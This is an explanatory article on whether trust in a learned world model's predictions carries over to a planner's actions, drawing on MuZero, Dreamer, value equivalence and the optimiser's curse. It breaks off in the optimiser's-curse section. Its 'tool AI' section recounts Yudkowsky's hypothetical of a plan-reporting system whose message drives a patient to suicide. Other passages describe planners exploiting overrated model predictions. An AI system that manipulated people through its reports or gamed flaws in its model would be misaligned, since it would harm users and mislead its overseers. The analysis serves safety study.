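# Learned world models paired with planners: does trust in the prediction carry over to the action?

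## What a world model, an objective and a planner are

In model-based decision making, an AI system predicts the consequences of its possible actions before it takes one. The world model makes the predictions, the objective is a rule that scores each predicted future, and the planner is a procedure that searches for the actions whose predicted future scores best. Chess programs have worked this way for decades, with the rules of chess coded by hand as the world model. Newer systems, such as Google DeepMind's MuZero and the Dreamer family, learn the world model from data. A learned model can be wrong, so it matters whether evidence that its predictions are good is also evidence that the chosen actions will be good.

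In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry "working models" of the world in their minds and try out actions there first. In 1990 Richard Sutton's Dyna program joined model learning, planning and acting in one loop. When Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented world models as a route to smarter machines, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Brodsky, in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, that AI had used them since the 1950s. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, found no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict, and some researchers apply the name to video generators that nobody uses to choose actions. A narrower, functional definition suits questions about decisions better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World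 Models*, define a world model as a learned model that predicts what happens in an environment given an action. By this definition, a weather forecast is not a world model, because it does not take an action as input.

### A robot with two routes

Suppose a robot carries medicine from a hospital's pharmacy to a ward. The *state* at each moment includes the robot's position, its battery charge, which doors are open and where people are standing. The robot takes an *action*, such as rolling forward or turning left, and the state changes. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. After each action the robot receives a number called the *reward*, which in this example is 1 when it delivers the medicine and 0 otherwise.

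The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, and it favours earlier rewards. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the process ends at the next step. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long survey of methods that learn from reward, works an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, if it arrives after 15 steps and about 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Suppose the robot has the same two options, with the service corridor taking 15 steps and the courtyard taking 17.

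The world model takes a state and an action and gives a probability for each possible next state, written p(s′ | s, a). Repeatedly feeding its output back in with a new action produces a *rollout*, a predicted sequence of future states. The robot cannot see round corners, so in practice the model starts from an estimate of the state that it builds from past observations. The objective gives each rollout a score, here the return. Control engineers usually reverse the sign and minimise a cost instead, which is equivalent. The planner compares the scores and chooses an action.

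Now suppose laundry trolleys sometimes block the corridor, and on those days a delivery sent that way fails. If the chance of a blockage is *p*, the corridor's expected return is 0.86 × (1 − *p*), which is higher than the courtyard's only while *p* is below about 2 percent. If the world model estimates *p* at 1 percent and the true figure is 10 percent, the model predicts 0.85 for the corridor and 0.84 for the courtyard. The planner therefore sends the robot down the corridor, where the actual return averages 0.77. The objective was sound and the planner chose correctly given the predictions. The rest of the model, including its forecast for the courtyard, may have been exactly right.

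### Search at run time and policies trained inside the model

*Planning and Learning*, Platt's lecture slides from Northeastern University, defines planning as any computation that uses a model to create or improve a policy. This deliberately broad definition covers two kinds of system that behave quite differently.

A *decision-time* planner searches while the robot is at work. From the current state, it rolls out candidate action sequences to a fixed horizon, scores them, takes the first action of the best one, observes the result, and starts again. This is slow. With four possible moves and a horizon of 15 steps, there are 4¹⁵ sequences to consider, slightly over a billion, even if every action has only one possible outcome. Practical planners therefore sample sequences, prune branches that cannot contain the best sequence, or grow a search tree where the results so far look promising.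 Many, including MuZero, also stop each rollout early and use a *value function*, a learned estimate of the return still to come.

A *background* planner does its computation before the robot has to act. The world model generates many rollouts, a learning algorithm adjusts a policy until it earns high returns in them, and the robot then acts from the policy without search. Dreamer works this way. The finished policy is fast, but it has to work in every situation the robot might meet, whereas a decision-time planner can compute a plan for the current one.

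Neither decision-time planning nor background planning is always better. *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compared versions of both that rely on value functions. The simplest versions performed equally well. Among modern versions, decision-time planners did as well as or better than background planners, including when the task changed after training.

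This difference matters for trust because it determines where a model's errors end up. When a planner searches at run time, as Wang and colleagues point out, the model stays inside the decision loop, and the search determines which parts of it matter. A policy that learned from imagined experience may never use the model again, but it keeps the model's biases. Correcting the faulty corridor forecast would fix the first robot at its next decision, while the second would need retraining.

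Keeping the predictor, the objective and the planner separate is a design choice, because an agent can plan without that separation. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, includes a class of agents with no explicit world model among those that plan at decision time.

### Why designers keep the parts separate

One reason to learn a world model is that it takes fewer samples than training a policy directly on reward without a model. Murphy notes that good model-free methods for Atari video games need millions of frames, equivalent to many days of play, to reach a level that people reach in minutes, and that OpenAI's controller for a robot hand needed 100 years of simulated data to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube.

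For safety, the attraction is that engineers can check the world model and the objective separately. They can test the world model before anything acts on its predictions by holding back a month of the robot's logs, running the model on them and comparing its forecasts with what happened. They can also read the objective and see, for example, that "1 for delivery, 0 otherwise" contains nothing about running into patients. A network that turns camera images straight into wheel commands has no such line to read. Much of this advantage disappears if the objective is itself a learned network. After an accident, separate parts also help investigators find out whether the system predicted the wrong future or predicted correctly and chose badly.

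One model can also serve many goals. If the hospital decides that the robot should also collect laundry, the robot can keep its model of the corridors, because they haven't changed. McGill University's *Model-Based RL* (2026), another set of lecture slides, argues more generally for learning models on the grounds that some parts of a problem stay the same when others change. A team can train a world model on recordings that contain no rewards and choose the objective later. Murphy thinks this is especially useful when the objective includes constraints that keep changing.

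All this makes it tempting to certify the predictor once and then attach whatever planner and objective the day requires.

### Trusting a predictor and trusting a planner

People who say they trust a predictor may mean that its average error over a set of test cases is low. They may also mean that it is *calibrated*, so that trolleys blocked the corridor on about a tenth of the mornings when it gave a 10 percent chance of a blockage. But a model that gave the long-run rate of blockages every morning, without using any observations from that day, would be perfectly calibrated and nearly useless for choosing a route on a given day. For systems that answer questions in words, trust may also mean *honesty*, which is when the answer a system gives matches the estimate it has computed.

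Trusting a planner, by contrast, means trusting that the actions it picks are acceptable. Moving from trust in the model's predictions to trust in the planner's actions, the *transfer of trust*, needs its own argument. Wang and colleagues, who reviewed 163 works on the safety of world models, hold that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety. In their example, a robot approaches an obstacle it can no longer see. Its internal state loses track of the obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner selects it. A short delay in execution then leaves no time to stop. They add that a model that only has to predict reward can treat two histories as identical even when they differ in the one fact that determines whether an action is safe. A delivery robot whose reward ignores patients has this problem, because its model does not need to track where they are.

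A large part of the difficulty is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a model was trained or tested on and those in which it is used. Some of the shift occurs because physical systems wear out and change. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* also warns that the most important events, such as rare faults and safety-critical failures, may never appear in a fixed training dataset.

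The planner causes the rest. Suppose the robot's training data come from human porters, who knew about the trolleys and nearly always took the courtyard. A test on held-back logs will consist almost entirely of courtyard trips, and the model will do well on it. The planner then uses the model to predict trips through the corridor, where it has little data. Murphy describes this as a standard failure of learning a model first and planning with it afterwards. The policy queries the model in states not covered by the data, the predictions there are unreliable, and the policy learns the wrong thing. The usual remedy is to alternate, letting the new policy gather data and retraining the model on the result. This works for games, but in a hospital the robot would make some of its mistakes among patients.

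A further problem, model exploitation, would remain even if the planner strayed no further than the porters did. Because the planner searches for plans with high scores, it tends to choose plans that are overrated.

### The dispute over "tool AI"

An early public argument about these questions concerned systems far more capable than a delivery robot. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had been assessing the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on giving future AI systems a safe objective. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute had overlooked a simpler option, a system that recommends a plan and leaves the action to the user. Google Maps, for example, considers many routes, scores each for distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change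 the settings. The program does not drive the car, and it has no reason to deceive anyone.

Karnofsky called such a system a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well. Karnofsky had sketched the idea a year earlier as a few lines of program code, in a conversation with Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*). A loop (the planner) passes every possible action to a prediction function (the world model), scores each predicted outcome with a utility function built from the user's request (the objective), and keeps the highest-scoring action. The last line reports that action to the user. An agent's program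 would differ only in that line, which would execute the action instead.

Karnofsky was motivated partly by distrust of certification. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even for an agent whose objective a hundred experts had checked. One failure he had in mind was a flaw in the AI's world model that shows up only after the AI has substantially changed its surroundings. In that case, the planner's own actions cause the distribution shift that exposes the flaw. With a tool, people could inspect plans and run experiments before acting.

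Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that year that deleting the last line removes less of the danger than it appears to. No real planner loops through every action. Even route finders use shortcuts, and a system that solves open-ended problems has to invent its candidate plans, so its output depends on the search method as well as the objective. The plans it reports can also be hard to explain or check. The chess computer Deep Blue could give no reason for recommending a pawn move except a tree of billions of positions, and a biologist who receives a DNA sequence that supposedly cures cancer may have no way of checking it. If a designer scores plans partly on how users react to the report, the system is then searching over things to tell people. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader in which someone asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system reports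 that death is certain, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

Karnofsky disagreed, saying that ordinary software keeps solving the problem of presenting opaque calculations to users. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in Netflix's contest for predicting film ratings, a blend of 107 algorithms whose individual recommendations would be much harder to explain than a route.

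In the hospital robot example, a tool that displays the corridor with a score of 0.85 makes the same mistake as the agent, but a porter who knows about the trolleys sees the route before the robot sets off. How much this protects depends on how well the reader can judge the plan independently of the tool. A porter can judge a route across a building well, but a reader may be able to judge very little about a DNA sequence. Karnofsky's argument is good for the software he was describing, but it weakens as plans become harder for their readers to check, and he was proposing the tool as a model for AI vastly more intelligent than people.

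A speaker in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* later put the point about search more bluntly, locating the problem in "the actual raw difficulty of the search" for powerful plans, which a system that only prints plans also faces. Yudkowsky returned to the point in a 2021 dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, where he tried describing the dangerous thing as a search for inputs to one function, whose result a second function scores. He expected the lethal system to have a setting that lets its operators increase the search depth, as MuZero does and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 does not.

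Ngo's proposal in that dialogue (Ngo and Yudkowsky) goes further than Karnofsky's, because it would drop much of the search as well as the last line. He suggested that systems trained mainly to predict might come to understand the world better than people do while lacking most of the machinery for pursuing goals. Yudkowsky granted that a system that only analysed data it had played no part in producing would be less dangerous than an active scientist. He doubted that this would be enough, because doing science also means designing experiments, which involves searching for a set-up whose results would distinguish one hypothesis from another.

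## How MuZero and Dreamer join prediction and planning

MuZero and the Dreamer family are probably the best-known agents that learn a world model and plan with it. MuZero, which Yudkowsky used as his example of a system with an adjustable search depth, plans at run time, while Dreamer plans during training. They also differ in what the model has to predict, which affects how far anyone can check the model before relying on it for a decision.

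### MuZero's model and its training

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by searching with a perfect simulator, built from rules its programmers had supplied. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the simulator with a trained neural network made up of three functions.

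The *representation function* h turns past observations, such as recent board positions or the last 32 screen images of a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. Applying it k times gives a rollout of k imagined steps:

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

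The *prediction function* f reads two more quantities off any hidden state. One is a value v, the estimated return still to come. The other is a probability p for each action, known as the *policy prior*, which tells the search which actions to look at first:

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

MuZero's hidden state only has to produce the right rewards, values and policies. It doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board position, or correspond to any real situation.

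To train the network, the algorithm takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes the position at time t, and feeds the next five actions that the player really took through g, one after another. At each step it compares three predictions with three targets and adds up the errors:

lₜ(θ) = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₜᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₜᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₜᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖², with k running from 0 to 5

Here u is the observed reward. The value target z is the final result in a board game; in a video game, it is the discounted reward over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the value after them. The policy target π is the search's distribution over moves at that position. The last term penalizes large network weights. Training adjusts all three functions together to minimize this sum.

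Two features of the loss matter for trust. It has no term for actions that nobody played, so it does not directly train the model to be right about them. Some of its targets also come from the search, so the planner helps to train the predictor.

### How the search chooses a move

MuZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of imagined futures from the current hidden state. Each simulation walks down the tree until it reaches an action it has not yet tried there. It then calls g and f once to add a new node, and passes the resulting estimate of the return back up the path. On the way down, it picks at each node the action with the highest value of

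Q(s, a) + C · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average return from earlier simulations that took action a. P is the policy prior, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action, and N(s) is the total for all actions at that node. The factor C starts at about 1.25 and grows very slowly. The second term is a bonus for actions with a high prior probability and few visits.

The prior strongly influences which moves the search tries. Suppose it gives a move a probability of 1 percent. After 800 simulations at that node, the bonus for trying that move is still only about 0.36, on a scale where returns run from 0 to 1. If another move already averages 0.6, the search finishes without trying the unlikely move. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games, then picks a real action according to how often the search visited each one.

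MuZero's prior partly replaces the rules of the game during search. MuZero blocks illegal moves only at the root of the search tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that this works because the network quickly learns not to propose actions that never occur in its training games. They also let the search continue past the end of a game, where the network has to learn to keep predicting the same value.

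MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041 percent of a human tester's, compared with 1,921 percent for R2D2, the best earlier agent, which had no world model.

### Value equivalence

A year later Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what models of this type do and do not capture. Their definition rests on the *Bellman operator*, which looks one step ahead. Given a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, it computes the expected reward for one step under π plus the discounted v of wherever that step leads:

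T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

Two models are *value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same answer under both models for every policy and function in those sets.

The hospital robot shows how loose this can be. Suppose that when the robot enters the corridor, it has a 0.9 probability of getting through to a place worth 1 and a 0.1 probability of getting stuck behind a trolley, which is worth 0. Suppose also that being in the hospital's loading bay is worth 0.9. A model that predicts that the robot always lands in the loading bay then gives the corridor the correct value, 0.9. For a planner that uses this value function, that model is interchangeable with an accurate one, even though it predicts a place the robot never reaches. But if the hospital wants to know how often the robot will block the corridor, the loading-bay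 model gives zero when the true answer is 10 percent of trips.

Adding policies and functions to the sets rules out more wrong models. For a world with |S| states, |A| actions and known rewards, Grimm and colleagues bound the dimension of the space of equivalent models by |S|(|S||A| − mk), where m is the number of independent policies and k the number of independent functions. The bound reaches zero, leaving only the true model, when there are as many policies as actions and as many functions as states. An agent that learns one task has far fewer of both, so many models remain equivalent. This was the attraction, because a network of limited size can use its capacity for what the task needs.

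A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), dropped the arbitrary functions and required only that the model give each policy in the set its correct value. If the set contains every deterministic policy, then the best policy according to the model is also the best in reality, but only as measured by the reward as written. The model may still be wrong about anything that does not affect value. For the delivery robot, that could include where patients go once it has passed them.

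It also depends on the set of policies being complete. If a policy is left out, nothing constrains the value the model assigns to it. Grimm and colleagues point out that if the missing policy was the only optimal one, the planner may return something worse. The model may also overrate a missing policy, leading the planner to choose it. Grimm and colleagues also show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training loss is an upper bound on the error in this kind of equivalence. But the loss covers only the policies that produced the training games, so any claim that a MuZero model is accurate needs to specify which policies it applies to.

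### Where MuZero's model is accurate

For *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They saved each network at several points in training. All three environments were deterministic, so the researchers could run any sequence of actions in the real game and compare the discounted rewards with the model's prediction.

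They began with the easiest case, the policy that had gathered the training data. The model's error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon lengthened, even within the 10 steps (5 in Breakout) over which they had trained it. So these models were not fully value equivalent even for the agent's own behaviour.

Next they tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two games, from states the agents commonly visited. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three games, and throughout training, the model made larger errors on the less likely sequences.

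A sensible planner may have no use for most of the unlikely sequences, so He and colleagues also used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate about the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models badly misjudged the better policies that the agent learned later. The pattern was less clear in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for policies to earn different rewards. This result is more worrying than the one about unlikely sequences, because a planner uses its model to improve on the current policy.

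The last experiments restored the search but replaced MuZero's value network with random rollouts inside the model, to isolate the model's contribution. The researchers compared a search guided by the learned policy prior with a "free" search whose prior treated all actions alike. Free search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much worse than with the true game, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Guided search improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by far less than it did with the true game, and it never beat the prior in Breakout.

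They then examined the search in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. With the policy prior, the search stayed closer to the actions the agent already favoured than without it, and the model's value errors on the simulated trajectories were smaller. The prior therefore keeps MuZero's search where the model is more accurate, as well as saving time, which is all it does in AlphaZero because AlphaZero has a perfect simulator.

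An earlier DeepMind study supports this but shows that planning can fail even when the dynamics are exact. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which expands every action in turn and ignores the prior. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even when the search used the true simulator. With the simulator, the search relied on only one learned part, the value function, so the dynamics model could not have been to blame. The value function was apparently wrong about positions that follow from actions the agent rarely takes, an error that even a perfect check of the dynamics would have missed.

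Hamrick et al. also trained a version of MuZero that had to reconstruct its observations. Its model was slightly more accurate, but the overall pattern of results did not change, so it is doubtful that value equivalence alone explains the weakness. He et al. are careful not to extend their conclusions to other algorithms, and their games are small. Still, the two studies used different tasks and planners, and in both, removing the prior was what hurt performance.

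Hamrick and colleagues measured what MuZero gains from planning by scoring several cut-down versions on eight tasks, from simulated robots to 9×9 Go. They set a random policy at 0 and full MuZero at 100. A version that looked only one step ahead reached a median of 46.7. Using deeper search to compute training targets raised this to 68.5, using it only to choose actions during training gave 66.7, and doing both gave 90.3. Search at test time accounted for the rest, and mattered mainly in Go and one control task. Most of the benefit therefore came during training, when the agent could find out from the game whether a promising move was good.

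These findings bear on whether engineers can certify a predictor once and then use it with any planner. MuZero's record at Go is evidence about the model, the value function and the prior working together. An engineer who kept the model but replaced the search with a more thorough one would be using the model on action sequences that the record doesn't cover.

### Dreamer's model and its imagined rollouts

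Dreamer's designers ask more of the model. The first version handled only continuous control tasks, such as moving simulated limbs, and the second surpassed human performance on Atari. The third, DreamerV3, appeared in *Nature* in a paper by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. Its world model is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries a memory from one step to the next:

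hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

The memory h summarises the past, including the actions. The encoder q maps the current image x to a compact description z. The dynamics predictor p predicts z from h alone. When the model rolls out future steps there are no images, so the prediction ẑ replaces z and the rollout continues from there. Further outputs use h and z to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the image.

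Three losses train this model. The prediction loss penalises errors in reconstructing the image and in predicting the reward and continuation signal. The dynamics loss trains the predictor to match the encoder's description, and the representation loss trains the encoder to produce descriptions that are easier to predict. The representation loss has a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for the others, because an encoder can make its descriptions perfectly predictable by leaving all information out of them. For the same reason, the dynamics and representation losses switch off once the gap between the predicted description and the encoder's is small enough.

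The planning takes place during training. Starting from states in the agent's recorded experience, the model rolls out 16 imagined steps with actions from a policy network, the *actor*. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the return from each imagined state, including what lies beyond the sixteenth step. The critic's training target combines predicted rewards with its own later estimates:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ((1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁)

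Here c is the predicted continuation signal, v is the critic's estimate, and λ sets how much the target relies on the rollout rather than the critic. Training makes an action more probable if its imagined return exceeds the critic's estimate and less probable if it falls short. In the real environment, the agent samples actions from the actor without looking ahead.

Errors in the model's dynamics, its predicted rewards or the critic can mislead the actor. Hafner and colleagues found a mild form of this problem at the start of training, when randomly initialised reward and critic networks can predict large rewards that do not exist, which delays learning. To prevent this, they set the output weights of both networks to zero at initialisation. They also train the critic partly on real recorded rewards, at a lower weight, which helps where rewards are hard to predict.

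With one fixed configuration, DreamerV3 performed well on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, and on Atari it beat MuZero using a fraction of the computation. Its best-known result is in Minecraft, where finding a diamond requires a chain of 12 items and takes experienced players about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 found diamonds in all ten training runs without the human recordings or hand-made curriculum that previous agents had used. Each run found them within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of game time. However, the researchers simplified the controls by making crafting a single action and speeding up block breaking.

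Experiments on 14 tasks also tested which training signal Dreamer's model depended on, by stopping either the image reconstruction or the reward and value predictions from shaping its representations. Dreamer relied mostly on reconstruction, whereas MuZero trains on reward, value and policy alone. This makes Dreamer's predictor easier to inspect, because an imagined rollout can be turned back into images and compared with what happened. Being able to make that comparison does not establish whether the 16-step rollouts that gave the actor the most predicted reward are accurate.

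### Dreamer 4 and learning from recordings

DreamerV3 learned by acting in its environment, which is risky outside games. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, learns from recordings instead. The agent trained on 2,541 hours of Minecraft play by paid contractors, including their mouse and keyboard actions, and did not play the game itself during training.

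Its world model combines a 1.6-billion-parameter transformer, the architecture behind large language models, with a 400-million-parameter network that compresses the video. The model first learns to predict video given actions. It then learns to predict the contractors' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks, which gives a policy that imitates people. Finally, reinforcement learning inside the model improves on that policy.

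Several choices in the last phase hold the policy near the recordings. It starts as a copy of the imitating policy, and every imagined rollout starts from a recorded situation. The transformer stays frozen while the small networks for policy and value learn. The most explicit restraint is a term in the policy's loss that penalises departure from a frozen copy of the imitator:

0.3 × KL[ π ‖ π_prior ]

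The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the order of its arguments matters. If the policy gives half its probability to an action that the imitator would choose once in a thousand times, and otherwise copies the imitator, the divergence is about 2.8. If the policy instead settles on one of two actions that the imitator chose equally often, the divergence is only 0.7. The penalty is thus fairly small when the policy selects among things people do, and much larger when it does what they almost never did. Hafner and colleagues give this as their reason for using a different order from the method they adapted.

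The algorithm also uses only the sign of an action's advantage, which shows whether the imagined return was above or below the critic's estimate. This choice was meant to balance tasks whose rewards differ in scale, but it has a similar effect, because an absurdly high imagined return pushes the policy no harder than one slightly better than expected.

The researchers tested the agent in the real game over 1,000 hour-long episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and obtained diamonds in 0.7 percent. An imitator built on Google's Gemma 3, a model pretrained on far more data, made the iron pickaxe in 11 percent. Dreamer 4 also succeeded more often and progressed faster than its own imitating policy from before the last training phase, and the improvement was larger for harder items. Practice inside the model therefore carried over to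 the real game, for a policy held close to human play. The diamond rate is a poor basis for comparing Dreamer 4 with DreamerV3, because only Dreamer 4 had to use the ordinary controls.

The predictor was also tested separately, by having a person try to complete 16 tasks inside the world model, which generated the game in response to their actions. The person could complete 14 tasks in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the best rival, a large version of a model called Oasis. In building tasks, Oasis would generate large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks, apparently because such structures often come next in the recordings. It therefore predicts the effects of actions poorly, even though it predicts Minecraft videos fairly well. Dreamer 4's model also has faults, since it keeps track of only the last 9.6 seconds and items in the player's inventory sometimes blur or change.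 If an item changes into something better, a person will probably dismiss it as a glitch, but a policy being trained in the model would be rewarded for causing the change.

### Fresh data and fixed data

An agent that keeps interacting with the world collects data that can correct its overoptimistic predictions. If the delivery robot's model underestimates the risk that a corridor is blocked, the planner keeps sending the robot that way, and after a few dozen trips the logs contain several blockages. After retraining on those logs, the model gives the corridor a lower score and the planner switches to the courtyard. Because the planner tends to choose actions the model overrates, the new data come from the places where correction is most useful.

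MuZero and DreamerV3 both collect new training data as they learn. In MuZero, a copy of the network, updated every 1,000 training steps, plays the games that supply the training data. If the search overrates a bad move and MuZero loses the game, the loss becomes a value target. DreamerV3 trains its model, critic and actor on stored experience while the agent is still collecting more.

Excess pessimism is harder to correct than excess optimism. If the model is too pessimistic about the courtyard, the planner avoids it and collects no data there. Designers add randomness to counter this. MuZero adds noise during its training games and picks moves at random in proportion to the search's visit counts, increasingly favoring the most-visited moves as training goes on. DreamerV3's actor gets a small bonus for keeping its choices varied.

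Even for optimistic errors, the correction comes only after the agent has made the mistake, and it stops when learning stops, so it gives no protection against changes after deployment. Fresh data make the model roughly accurate about what the agent is doing now, but they do not seem to make it accurate in general. He and colleagues found that each MuZero model was most accurate for the agent's policy at that point in training, despite a steady supply of new games.

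With fixed data, even that check is missing. If the recorded data misrepresents the corridor or leaves it out, nothing inside the model will reveal the error, and more training gives the policy more chances to exploit it. A variant of MuZero called Reanalyze reruns the search on old games with the latest network, which gives better policy and value targets. It scored well on Atari with a hundredth of the usual play. But the rewards in those games are still only for the actions actually taken.

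For this reason, Dreamer 4 has to rely on its policy prior for a check that its predecessor got from the environment. MuZero's policy prior restrains its search in a similar way, but training keeps updating that prior towards the search's results, and the games keep testing it. Dreamer 4's prior is learned from the contractors' behaviour and then stays fixed. This makes the agent more predictable, but it also limits how far the agent can improve on the contractors.

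### How separate the parts are

MuZero nominally has a predictor, an objective and a planner, but they are hard to separate because one loss trains the model to predict reward, value and the policy produced by its search. If the designers change the reward, they have no reason to expect the old hidden states to contain what the new task needs. An auditor can compare predicted rewards and values with real ones, but has no picture of the imagined future to examine.

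DreamerV3 is closer to the modular ideal. Its actor and critic are separate networks, its rollouts can be viewed as video, and most of the model's training signal does not come from reward. But the actor is trained on a specific model and reward, so replacing either means retraining the actor. The actor also takes the model's recurrent state and encoded image as input when it acts, so encoder errors affect its actions in the real environment even though the agent is no longer imagining rollouts.

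Dreamer 4 puts nearly everything into one transformer, but its designers took more care than the designers of the other systems to stop the objective from influencing the predictions. The policy and reward outputs can use the model's internal state, but the part that predicts the future has no access to the agent's task. Otherwise, the model could learn that recordings labelled "mine a diamond" tend to end with a diamond, and predict one whatever the agent did. The training data posed a similar risk, because half of it consisted of sequences in which a contractor completed a task, and a model that learned the game's dynamics from those would be biased towards predicting success. To avoid these "optimistic generations", Hafner and colleagues trained the dynamics only on the other half, which was sampled evenly from all the recordings. Keeping the networks separate seems to matter less than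 what information can pass between them.

Some agents have no separate world model at all, and one might hope that questions about the predictor simply do not arise for them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that for sufficiently capable agents they do. Their agent receives a goal made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its probabilities do not change. Then the agent's policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

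√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof derives this estimate from the agent's choices between two incompatible goals. For example, a robot could be asked to choose between "make 100 corridor trips and be blocked at most k times" and "make 100 corridor trips and be blocked more than k times". A competent robot changes its choice at a k near the number of blockages it should expect, so that k can be used to estimate the probability of a blockage. The researchers tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

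The result fits with value equivalence. Grimm and colleagues showed that a model must get closer to the true environment as it has to work for more policies and functions, and the same happens here as an agent's goals become longer and more varied. A second theorem shows that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action need not encode any transition probabilities. MuZero, trained on one game at a time, does not meet the first theorem's conditions, so its model's poor performance on unfamiliar policies does not contradict that theorem.

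The bound is still loose for rare events. For an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, it allows an error of about 1.5 percentage points on an event whose true probability is 1 percent. The estimate could be as high as 2.5 percent, and 2 percent was enough to change the delivery robot's route. Richens and colleagues note that imperfect agents may not need to learn some low-probability transitions at all.

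Richens and colleagues see the theorem as good news for safety, since it suggests that auditors could extract a world model from a capable agent that was built without one and use it to check the agent's plans. But the theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. It also shows that competent action implies accurate prediction, whereas trusting an agent's actions because its predictions are accurate requires the converse. Richens and colleagues mention agents that have learned a good world model and still fail at their goals because they plan badly. An agent could also predict accurately and plan well for the wrong objective.

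## Why average accuracy does not vouch for the chosen action

A planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted score tends to pick an overrated one, even if the world model underrates plans as often as it overrates them. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about decision analysts who estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate, but the argument applies to any procedure that ranks options by imperfect estimates.

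### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler assume that the estimates are *unbiased*, meaning that the errors for each option would average out to zero if the analysts repeated the study many times. They then ask by how much the estimate for the chosen option exceeds its true value, and call the average excess the *expected disappointment*. It is never negative. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let c be the option with the highest estimate and b the option with the highest true value. Then

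estimate(c) − value(c) ≥ estimate(c) − value(b) ≥ estimate(b) − value(b)

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher value than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than c. The right side is the error for one fixed option, which averages zero, so the disappointment on the left must average zero or more.

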